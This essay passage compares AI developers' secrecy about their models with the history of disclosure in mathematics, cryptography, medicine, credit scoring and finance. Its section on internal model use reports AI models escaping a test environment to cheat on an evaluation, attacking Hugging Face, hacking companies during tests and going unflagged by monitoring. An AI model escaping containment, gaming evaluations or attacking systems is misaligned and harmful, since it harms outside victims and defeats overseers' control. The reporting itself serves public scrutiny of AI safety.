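Companies can also discourage staff from speaking after they leave. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, summarises a Washington Post report on a clause that forbids employees to disparage the company. Many employees at DeepMind's London laboratory signed it as a condition of their jobs. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. Wilkins notes doubts about whether Google would ever enforce it, or legally could. One employee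 thought this hardly mattered because the clause was meant "to basically intimidate people".

A company can also publish its safety findings after customers have started using the product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reports that Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week after first saying this, Google still had not published the card. Earlier that year, OpenAI had been weeks late with the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool. Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) reports that 60 British politicians accused Google in August of breaking its safety pledges. The delay may have lost Google some goodwill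 in Parliament, but by then customers had been using the model for five months.

The documented cases concern harms, weaknesses and timing. None shows a developer understating a model's capabilities to a regulator, which would be the most dangerous kind of dishonesty. A developer might be tempted to do so if a high rating triggered strict rules. OpenAI, by contrast, said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest danger level in the company's own rules.

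### Models at work inside the company

Developers say the least about models that only their own staff can use. Staff use a model for research and testing before it goes on sale, sometimes long before, and customers cannot see what it does during that time.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a briefing that two researchers from the think tank GovAI gave in Washington in September 2026. Alan Chan said that models inside the laboratories had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the companies often had not applied internal safeguards to them. The evaluations that companies publish before a release might therefore not represent how they had used the model.

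OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed some failures to control their models. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic said that its Claude models had been running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

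Testers have good reason to switch safeguards off, since they can't measure how well a model could attack if it refuses to attack anything. But the public safety report describes a product with its safeguards on, and a reader may reasonably assume that the company applies at least as much protection to the more powerful model it has in-house.

Staying silent about internal use does a developer almost no harm while all goes well, since no customer is affected and no rival learns anything. Silence becomes harmful to the developer when a model breaks into someone else's computers, because the victim then has its own evidence and reasons to publish. Developers also have trouble separating what would alarm the public from what would help a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings between laboratories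 and evaluators, who said information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property.

### Results that anyone can check

Readers don't have to trust a developer if outsiders can test what its model produces. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof is right or wrong no matter who wrote it.

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but mathematicians could not yet read most of the solutions. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It did not release the model or explain how it worked.

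People could check the proofs despite the secrecy. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which authors must spell out every step of a proof. A small, well-understood program can then confirm that each step follows from the last, and it needs no information about where the proof came from. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but this is much less work than checking the whole argument.

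For the other papers, readers have to find the mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first withdrawals, on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 more that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they call normal for mathematics at this level. The sign error lasted less than a day after publication, whereas an error in a secret method could have survived for years.

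People could check the theorems with little need to trust OpenAI. The company gained credit for them without revealing anything a competitor could copy, so checkable results are an attractive form of disclosure for a secretive developer.

### What a correct result leaves out

A proof does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. Readers who want to know what the model could do for them need these facts and depend on the developer to provide them.

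In August 2026 OpenAI had published ten earlier results in mathematics and computer science from an internal version of Astra, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Readers of the Arena likewise saw the best score but not the number of tries.

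OpenAI filled this gap in October, when it said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 372 problems on which the model made progress were therefore about 9% of the total. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of the total. That is an impressive result for problems that had defeated mathematicians, some for decades. It is also well below the 45% success rate that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement, though the earlier problems may have been easier.

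The number of failures also changes the cost. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each problem on which the model made no progress took as much, OpenAI paid for nearly 11 attempts per success, and each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still little compared with a mathematician's salary, but a university deciding whether to buy the service would want the larger figure.

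OpenAI disclosed less about human help. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the company said most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues found that it had published prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. A single prompt can be one line or several pages of expert hints, so outsiders can't judge how much human help most of the results involved.

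Some mathematicians objected to the secrecy even where the proofs were correct. OpenAI had approached several about joining an external advisory board, but they formed an independent, unpaid group instead. The nine members listed in AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written after more than 600 mathematicians and others had replied to a survey, gave advice on how to release such results but also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The group argued that authors should understand their own proofs and answer questions about them, because the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. Checking proofs by computer does not meet this objection, because a computer can certify a proof that nobody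 understands.

A dispute over human help has become public in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October. Biologists can look up the sequences and test the enzymes in the lab, much as mathematicians can check a proof.

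But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the system was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his former team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times reported Anthropic as saying that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

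Anthropic's reply addresses copying but not guidance, the explanation Mestre favoured. Two teams that know the same field may also look in the same place independently, as scientists often do. The enzymes would be identical in every case, so laboratory tests cannot show which explanation is right. The full instructions to the agents, with a record of where people stepped in, would be much better evidence. A drug company could also learn from them whether it could repeat the work with Claude alone or would need to hire someone who already knew where to look.

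## How science and cryptography came to distrust secrets

A drug company that can't tell how much of a discovery Claude made alone has much the same problem as a sixteenth-century prince hiring a mathematician. The prince could not follow the work, so he relied on other mathematicians to judge it, and anyone who wanted a post had to show them what he could do. Cryptographers later came to distrust secret cipher designs too, and neither change required a general law on disclosure.

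### Patrons who could not judge

Before open science became an institution, people who learned something useful about nature had good reasons to keep it secret. *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'* (David, 2001) gives several examples. Merchants could profit from a new trade route for as long as their competitors didn't know about it. Craftsmen guarded their recipes, sometimes because their guilds required it. Alchemical tradition held that knowledge giving power over material things should not reach the "vulgar multitude". Secrets were valuable enough that a ruler who wanted a foreign craft in his territory might grant an immigrant expert a monopoly, so that the expert could train local apprentices without having to compete with them later.

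Rulers supported scholars partly for practical help with things like maps and artillery, and partly for prestige. A useful invention might have to stay secret, but a ruler gained prestige only if other people knew about his scholars' work, and he gained more if his scholars were more famous than his rivals'. Galileo understood this. In 1610 he named the moons he had discovered around Jupiter after the Medici family, then urged Cosimo II de' Medici, the Grand Duke of Tuscany, to give telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the moons for themselves.

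The growing use of mathematics made scholars harder for patrons to judge. A duke could hear whether a musician played well, but he probably couldn't tell whether a proof was correct, and he would look foolish if he hired a fraud. Mathematical skill was a credence good, like car repair. David argues that patrons therefore left the judging to other mathematicians. From the mid-sixteenth century, mathematicians wrote to one another about new results, set public puzzles, offered prizes and held open contests. Few patrons paid well or reliably enough for a scholar to depend on one court, so he needed a reputation that would impress several.

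Contestants could win these contests without revealing their methods. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia won one by solving cubic equations with a secret technique, which became public only when Gerolamo Cardano published it ten years later. Similarly, in 2026 OpenAI published proofs but not the model that had found them. Public demonstrations of skill were therefore only a step toward open science, in which researchers also disclose how they got their results.

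David infers the patrons' reasoning from economic theory and from careers like Galileo's. He doesn't compare the earnings of mathematicians who published with those of mathematicians who kept quiet. He also contrasts Europe's many rival courts with imperial China, which had the talent but did not develop open science under its single government. But China differed from Europe in many other ways, so the contrast can't show that rivalry between courts produced open science.

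David argues that experiments and mathematics alone can't explain why scientists became open, because company laboratories now use the same methods as universities but keep many of their results secret.

Historians also disagree about the origins of scientific academies such as the Royal Society, founded in London in 1660. Some think research had become too expensive for private patrons and needed a new kind of organisation. David sides with the historian David Lux, who argues that scientists joined the kinds of organisation other scholars already had, and changed their own practices only afterwards. Europeans founded about 2,500 learned societies between 1500 and 1800, at least 700 of them in the sixteenth century, and most were not mainly about science. If Lux is right, the difficulty of judging mathematicians doesn't explain how the societies began, though it may explain why scientists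 found them useful for showing off their work.

Secrecy remained useful elsewhere. Alchemists still practised it in the eighteenth century, and *The Republic of Open Science* (David, 2014) describes commercial research based on proprietary information as a partner that can make open science more productive. An AI developer that sells access to its models is doing commercial research, so the history of court mathematicians gives little reason to expect it to publish its methods.

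### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptography is a closer comparison, because companies sold secret ciphers and told customers that the secrecy protected them. A cipher has a design, the procedure for scrambling messages, and a key, a short piece of secret information that determines how the procedure scrambles a particular message. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that only the key should need to be secret. The second of his six requirements for a military cipher was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

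Kerckhoffs's main reason was practical. The French army used a code dictionary, and the more officers carried a copy, the more likely the enemy was to capture one. Only commanders-in-chief could safely use such a system. An officer could memorise a key, however. If an army has issued 500 dictionaries and loses one, it must replace all 500, but if the enemy learns a key, the officers only have to agree on a new word. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who quote Kerckhoffs often forget his requirement that the key be easy to change.

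Kerckhoffs also had evidence that secret systems didn't stop experts. During a war between Russia and Turkey, a coded message reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not have the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer read the message within hours. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to accept only methods that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

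Some specialists thought a cipher needed to last only three or four hours, because battlefield orders soon lose their value. Kerckhoffs answered that a message from a besieged town might matter for much longer. Once the enemy had broken one message, it could also read every later message that used the same key.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon developed a general theory of encryption and restated Kerckhoffs's principle as "the enemy knows the system being used". This assumption makes a cipher's strength easier to estimate. An attacker who knows everything except the key, and has found no shortcut, must try the keys one by one. A key of n bits (ones and zeros) has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a secret design, because its safety depends on how soon somebody steals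 it or works it out.

The principle tells designers to assume that the enemy knows the design, but doesn't require them to publish it. Hall and colleagues, who drew lessons for AI from the history of computer security, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object that people then rely on the secrecy, and that it keeps out researchers who would have reported mistakes. A spy agency that wants to read police messages will reverse-engineer a cipher without permission, but many honest researchers won't.

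### The TETRA ciphers

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 120 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed it in the 1990s and kept its four ciphers secret. Radio manufacturers could see the ciphers if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but most buyers had to take the ciphers' quality on trust.

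In 2023 researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue announced that they had recovered the ciphers from a Motorola radio they had bought online. According to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, one of the ciphers, TEA1, was advertised as having an 80-bit key, but a hidden step cut the key to 32 bits.

An 80-bit key has about a million million million million possible values, while a 32-bit key has about four billion. A computer that could try every 32-bit key in one minute would need more than 500 million years to try every 80-bit key. The researchers broke the weakened key in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop.

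Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told Zero Day that the designers had weakened TEA1 to satisfy export controls. He acknowledged that the cipher's true strength was not public, and said even the TETRA working group had not known it until the designers delivered the cipher. An ETSI spokeswoman said the manufacturers had known and could have advised their customers.

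Secrecy let companies sell a weak cipher as a strong one, but better ciphers were kept secret too. According to Crypto Museum, Midnight Blue found no weaknesses in TEA2, the cipher for European emergency services. Alich, Askeland and colleagues (2024) later published the first thorough public study of TEA3, a version for emergency services outside Europe. They found a structure that looked at first like a deliberate weakness, but could not turn it into a practical attack. A buyer who assumed every secret cipher was weak would therefore have been right about TEA1 but wrong about TEA2, and had no way to tell the two apart.

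Murgatroyd also pointed out that the other flaws Midnight Blue found were in TETRA's protocol, the rules for how radios communicate, which had been public all along. Yet ETSI learned of those flaws only from Midnight Blue. Hall and colleagues, citing the security specialist Bruce Schneier, caution that publishing a design helps only if competent people study it.

ETSI had meanwhile produced three new ciphers, which it promoted as protection against attacks by quantum computers. It planned to keep these secret too, which Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended. Security specialists, customers and some of ETSI's own members objected. Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* reports that about 30 member organisations then agreed to publish all seven ciphers. In its announcement, ETSI (2023) said that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before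 a cipher is widely used.

Experts had rejected secret ciphers long before this. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called the idea "very 1960s and 1970s and quaint". But customers had bought TETRA radios for 25 years, so expert disapproval alone had not made secrecy unprofitable. Export controls and licences limited which ciphers they could buy, and some customers did not know that stronger ones existed. Pressure on ETSI worked only after somebody demonstrated a particular flaw.

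Hall and colleagues describe a similar change in the handling of personal data. Companies such as AOL and Netflix released records with people's names removed, although some researchers doubted that this was safe. Organisations became more cautious after researchers showed that they could identify some of the people in the records.

### An open competition

The US government chose its Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) through a public competition. The previous standard dated from 1977, and in 1993 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) decided that faster computers and better methods of attack were making it vulnerable. In 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidates to replace it and asked cryptographers around the world to look for faults in them. It cut the list to five, invited more analysis, and in 2000 chose Rijndael, the work of two Belgians. *Development of the Advanced Encryption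 Standard* (Smid and Foti, 2021) describes the process as a joint effort by government, industry and academics.

Designers had to publish their ciphers to enter the competition. Entrants had a reason to look for faults in rival designs, so the candidates received the expert attention that TETRA's public protocol had lacked. NIST required the winning cipher to be free for anyone to use, so the winners gained a reputation instead of licence fees, much like David's mathematicians. Companies could still charge for products that contained the cipher.

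Open competitions can also eliminate a bad design before people depend on it. In a later NIST competition, for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers, researchers broke a leading candidate called SIKE before it became a standard. Such testing takes years, and passing it doesn't prove that a cipher is safe.

The financial benefit of this openness is uncertain. Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018), in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, a study for NIST, estimated that AES was worth $844.5 million to 74 survey respondents, valued as of 1996, and extrapolated from the survey to a benefit of $250 billion for much of the US economy, valued as of 2017. At the 7% annual rate that the study gives as the government's cost of capital, the $844.5 million would have grown to only about $3.5 billion by 2017, so most of the $250 billion comes from extrapolation. Schneier,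 whose team had designed one of the five finalists, wrote in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* (Schneier on Security, 2018) that he had "no idea how to even begin to assess" the study. The study also compares AES with having no such standard, not with a standard that NIST had chosen in secret.

No law made cryptographers publish their designs, but NIST was choosing the cipher that would protect sensitive federal information. A company that hoped to sell to the government therefore had a strong reason to adopt the winner.

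### What carries over to AI

Hall and colleagues think AI developers should describe the limits of their systems the way security engineers do. An engineer writes a threat model, which lists the attacks a system is meant to withstand and those it isn't. A messaging service, for example, might promise to hide what people write but not whom they write to. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to describe their systems' limits so completely that anyone who thinks of a new danger can look up whether the system is meant to withstand it. That would be difficult for a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes, but a developer could do it for a single safeguard.

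They also recommend better treatment of people who report faults. Software companies used to threaten these people with legal action, and some still do, but many now pay them. Researchers typically tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix the problem. Hall and colleagues see AI developers repeating the earlier hostility, for example through terms of service that discourage outsiders from looking for flaws.

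Their third lesson is that openness can protect people who will never read what a company discloses. Most people don't understand encryption, but they benefit when experts have checked it. Hall and colleagues concede that users seldom demand transparency and that companies have little incentive to provide it, so on their account customers alone did not make secrecy unprofitable. They suggest that regulation may help.

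They answer the worry about innovation by saying that greater openness does not appear to have crippled the security industry. However, security companies gave up less than AI developers would. A manufacturer can publish its cipher and still sell radios, but a developer that published its model's weights would let other companies run the model without paying.

The weights also don't fit Kerckhoffs's division between a public design and a small secret key. An AES key has at most 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and its owner can replace it quickly. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about 60 billion times as much space, and replacing them means training another model. Because the model's behaviour depends on its weights, outsiders could not predict it even if the developer published everything else. Hall and colleagues make a similar point about training data, which shapes a model's behaviour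 but may contain private information that a developer should not publish.

A developer can also keep its secrets longer than ETSI could. Every TETRA radio contained the ciphers, so Midnight Blue could obtain them by buying one. Customers of a closed model receive only its answers, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. Thieves might still take the weights, and rivals can learn from the answers.

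Kerckhoffs was concerned with enemies who wanted to read messages, not competitors who wanted to copy a product, so his principle is a poor argument against keeping a training method from rivals. It is more relevant to a developer that keeps the workings of its safeguards secret. A filter that stops dangerous requests only while nobody knows its rules has the same weakness as the French army's dictionary. The comparison is still imperfect. Hall and colleagues note that an AI system can become less useful when people know which measure it optimises and start to game it, and they know of no good equivalent in security.

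Failures are also harder to agree on with AI systems. Some weaknesses in ciphers are debatable, as TEA3 shows, but a cipher has clearly failed once a stranger reads a message without the key. If a chatbot gives dangerous help in response to one harmful request in 10,000, its developer could call that a good record, while a critic could call the same rate a failure because a million such requests would produce 100 dangerous answers.

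Faults in a model may also be harder to repair, which is the main reason the AI researcher Sam Marks, cited by Hall and colleagues, asks whether biosecurity might be a better comparison. A precise claim would at least make a failure easier to recognise. TEA1 embarrassed ETSI because 32 bits is plainly less than 80. One counterexample is enough to disprove a developer's claim that its safeguards block every request of a certain kind. If the developer says only that they reduce the risk, an outsider would need to know how often they fail.

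## How law and gatekeepers forced disclosure in medicine and credit

Embarrassment was enough to make ETSI publish its ciphers, though nobody had the power to force it to. That pressure had less effect on makers of secret remedies, drug companies with disappointing trials and the company behind American credit scores. They disclosed more when a legislature ordered it, or when a gatekeeper such as a medical journal could refuse them something they needed.

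### Secret remedies

Patent medicines were branded remedies that Americans bought without a prescription in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Almost none had a patent, as the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Patent Medicines and Drug Laws of the 20th Century* points out. A patent would have required the maker to publish the recipe. Secrecy made the product harder to copy, but it also meant that a parent who bought a syrup to quiet a baby might not know that it contained morphine.

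In 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams estimated that Americans would spend about $75 million on these medicines that year. He credited the trade's success mainly to advertising, and predicted that the business would be dead in five years if newspapers, magazines and medical journals refused its advertisements (reproduced in Museum of the City of New York, 2015). Secrecy helped the advertisers because they could promise almost anything about a medicine when the public didn't know what was in it, but there is no way to tell how much of the $75 million was due to secrecy.

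*A Normal Market* disputes that the trade depended on deception. It argues that buyers and doctors held similar false beliefs about medicine, and that the makers sincerely believed in their products. If so, the makers weren't knowingly hiding that their remedies failed. But they did know whether a bottle contained opium, which buyers often didn't.

Harvey Wiley, the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist, campaigned for a federal law with the support of the American Medical Association and women's clubs, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site. Some producers also wanted a law. Law and Libecap (2004) conclude in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* that these producers hoped regulation would give them an advantage over competitors.

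The Pure Food and Drug Act (U.S. Congress, *Federal Food and Drugs Act 1906*, 1906) banned misleading labels and required labels to name any opiates and certain other drugs, including alcohol and cocaine, but it didn't require manufacturers to publish their recipes. The Secretary of Agriculture had to send evidence of a violation to a federal prosecutor, along with the chemists' analysis, and the government published the court's judgment.

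Accounts differ on how the Act affected the trade. The Digital Public Library of America's *Patent Medicine, 1860-1920* credits regulation with ending the patent-medicine era, while the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Dose of History* describes a gradual decline and attributes it to a political and moral backlash. The economist Werner Troesken calculated in 2010 that real spending per person on patent medicines grew 114-fold between 1810 and 1939, while real income per person grew fivefold. His figures cover too long a period to isolate the Act's effect, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that it ended the industry.

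The labels may have helped some buyers avoid opiates. Brecher (1972), in *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs*, writes that the Act and the campaigns around it "no doubt helped curb the making of new addicts", and reports that opiate addiction fell modestly from its peak in the 1890s until 1914. The fall began years before the Act, so the labels can explain only part of it.

Sellers soon found ways around the Pure Food and Drugs Act. It covered labels but not advertisements, so makers could keep promoting their promises in newspapers. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that its ban on false labeling covered claims about a medicine's contents but not about what it cured. Congress banned fraudulent claims of cures the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy says prosecutions did little to deter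 the industry because fraud was so hard to prove. Some sellers used the law as an endorsement. Advertisements for Dr. J. O. Lambert's Syrup of Pine Tar called it "guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act", although the manufacturer, not the government, made the guarantee.

### Unwelcome trial results

A century later, drug companies had to test their products, but they could still choose which tests doctors heard about. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing trials in which its antidepressant Paxil had failed to help depressed children. The company denied wrongdoing, settled for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials.

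A researcher could also mislead doctors with a trial that did appear in a journal. Suppose a drug does nothing and its maker measures 20 unrelated outcomes, such as blood pressure, strokes and days in hospital. By the usual statistical standard, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%.

The researcher can then present the lucky outcome as the one the trial was designed to test. This is the same trick as testing 27 versions of a chatbot and publishing the best score. Readers can't detect it unless they know what the researcher had planned to measure.

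Medical journals had the power to stop this because companies needed them to persuade doctors. In 2004 a committee of editors from journals including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* announced that they would not publish a new trial unless its organisers had entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on the US government's register, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. In 2007 Congress required the organisers of most drug trials beyond the earliest stage to post their results as well, normally within a year of finishing, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for failing to do so.

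The best-known evidence that registration changed what researchers reported comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

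Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to switch their main measure, at least 48% of the later trials could have reported a success, not far below the 57% among the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using placebo comparisons barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so a switch to comparing new drugs with existing ones is unlikely to explain the fall. Industry involvement can't easily explain it either, since companies contributed to 23 of the later trials and would have preferred good results. Better routine care is harder to dismiss, because a new treatment adds less when patients are already doing well. The heart institute's greater involvement in running the trials is another possible explanation. They do not claim that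 registration caused the change.

The dates in their list are another reason for caution. Thirteen of the 25 later trials came out before 2005, so the journals' rule can't have affected them. Eighteen had received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many must have registered after they began. Registering halfway through a trial limits a researcher's freedom to change the main outcome, but less than registering before seeing any patients. The heart trials' results were also unusually discouraging. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials from across medicine and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

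Honest results can reduce a company's sales. In 2002, one of the registered heart trials found that a common hormone treatment for women after menopause did more harm than good. Prescriptions for Prempro, the brand used in the trial, fell by about two-thirds within a year. Kaplan and Irvin cite an estimate that the trial returned about $140 in benefits for every dollar spent. Most of those benefits went to patients and insurers, so the manufacturer would have had little reason to pay for such a trial.

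Compliance has been patchy. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials that US law required to report results, 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. Regulators had not yet fined anyone. Journals were lax too, which Goldacre and other colleagues could detect only because trials' registered plans were public. When they compared 67 trials in five leading journals with those plans, they found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to write to the editor about.

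### The three-digit number

Fair Isaac, an American company now called FICO, sells lenders a score between 300 and 850 that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. It calculates the score from the person's credit record with a secret formula. In the 1990s, its agreements also prevented lenders from showing borrowers their scores. The company argued that people would misunderstand a score without its context or try to manipulate it.

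Keeping its formula secret protected Fair Isaac from imitators. Withholding scores from applicants mostly spared the company and the lenders from complaints, since an applicant who didn't know her score couldn't ask why it was low.

In early 2000 the online lender E-Loan started showing customers their credit scores for free, presumably to attract borrowers. Within weeks the credit bureau that supplied E-Loan's data cut it off. The dispute drew attention to the rule against showing consumers their scores, and in September 2000 California passed a law that gave them a right to see their scores from July 2001. Fair Isaac had meanwhile published a list of the factors it used. In March 2001, before the law took effect, it began selling people their own scores online for $12.95. Congress extended the right nationwide in 2003, although the credit bureaus could still charge a reasonable fee.

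Disclosure doesn't seem to have hurt Fair Isaac's business. Its revenue rose from just under $300 million in the year to September 2000 to about $330 million the following year. Most of this came from lenders, who still needed the scores, so the growth doesn't prove that disclosure helped the company. But consumers who might have complained became customers. The formula is still secret. Fair Isaac says that payment history counts for roughly 35% of a score and the amount owed for 30%, but a borrower can't use those figures to calculate how much a missed payment would lower her score.

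The credit bureaus profited from the public's new interest in credit scores by selling people scores calculated with formulas that lenders seldom used. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated in 2012 that one consumer in five would get a meaningfully different score from the one a lender saw. In 2017 it ordered Equifax and TransUnion, two of the three big bureaus, to pay more than $23 million in refunds and fines for deceiving people about the scores they sold.

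### Visible prices and harder products

A seller can also obey a disclosure rule while making the disclosed fact less useful. In October 2014, three Swiss issuers of structured products, which are household investments with complicated formulas, began to publish the total yearly cost of each new product. Two more followed in March 2015. No law required this, and Vontobel, one of the five, said it wanted to build trust among investors.

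Straumann (2020), in *Essays in Empirical Finance*, compared these five issuers with 12 that did not disclose their costs. He studied 12,342 products of the most popular type. Such a product pays a high fixed rate of interest and returns the buyer's money in full unless the share it depends on falls to a set barrier, in which case the buyer may bear the loss. An issuer can complicate the product by, for example, linking it to several shares. Straumann counted such features much as Célérier and Vallée had.

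Within two months of publishing their costs, the five issuers had added about 13 more features per 100 products than the others. After nine months the difference had grown to 28 per 100. A standard product has three features, so complexity rose by 4.3% relative to the others in the first two months and by a total of 9.3% after nine.

Complexity had a large effect on how buyers responded to price, even though these increases look small. People bought less of a product when it cost more than a similar one, but this reaction was weaker for complicated products. Straumann estimated that 28 extra features per 100 products would make buyers 20% to 33% less sensitive to price, depending on the method. An issuer with complicated products could therefore publish its costs and lose fewer customers over them.

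The issuers chose to disclose, so something else might have led them to both publish their costs and change their products. Célérier and Vallée had found European products growing more complex long before this, although a general trend would have affected all 17 issuers. Straumann found no sign that the five had been diverging from the others beforehand. He also compared Vontobel's Swiss products with those it sold in Germany, where issuers already published their costs, and found that the Swiss products had grown more complex relative to the German ones. Vontobel was the only one of the five he could test this way. He also couldn't rule out that published costs had driven away the best-informed buyers and left the issuers with customers who cared less about price.

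Some sellers publish incorrect costs. Since 2018 the European Union has required issuers of such products to state their costs in a standard document. These costs are normally hard to check because they depend on a disputed estimate of what the product is worth. Shkel (2024), in *Can you trust the numbers?*, avoided the problem by pairing products whose payouts add up to a fixed sum. For example, one product might pay the price of a share, up to €100, while another pays the amount by which the share price falls below €100. If the share ends at €80, they pay €80 and €20; if it ends at €130, they pay €100 and nothing. The pair always pays €100, so its fair price depends only on interest rates and the risk that the bank fails.

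If the fair price of the pair is €96 and the bank charges €98, the buyer pays about 2.1% in costs, regardless of the figure in the document. Shkel applied this test to prices from five days in 2023 and found that only two of eight issuers stated their costs adequately across their whole range. Most of the others greatly understated them. Earlier research had found that most issuers' figures were reasonable on average, but a buyer needs an accurate figure for the product she is considering.

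### Grades in restaurant windows

Researchers once regarded restaurant hygiene grades as the great success of mandatory disclosure. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county voted for grade cards a month later, and from January 1998 inspectors gave restaurants a letter grade to display in the window. At least at first, only some cities required restaurants to display it.

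In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie reported that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. A restaurant's score had previously made no difference to its revenue, but with the cards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Voluntary display worked nearly as well as compulsory display. That would fit the theory of unravelling, in which customers take silence as a bad sign, but the restaurants may also have expected display to become compulsory soon.

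The fall in illness impressed officials most. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that somebody cited the illness finding in support of grading in 61% of the debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues found that the evidence that restaurant grade cards reduced hospital admissions doesn't hold up. Southern California had suffered a huge salmonella outbreak. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994, four years before the cards were introduced, and had been falling since. The original study began its hospital data in 1995 and compared Los Angeles with all the rest of California, so the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the cards. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern Californian counties, they found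 nearly identical "effects" in places that had not changed their grading.

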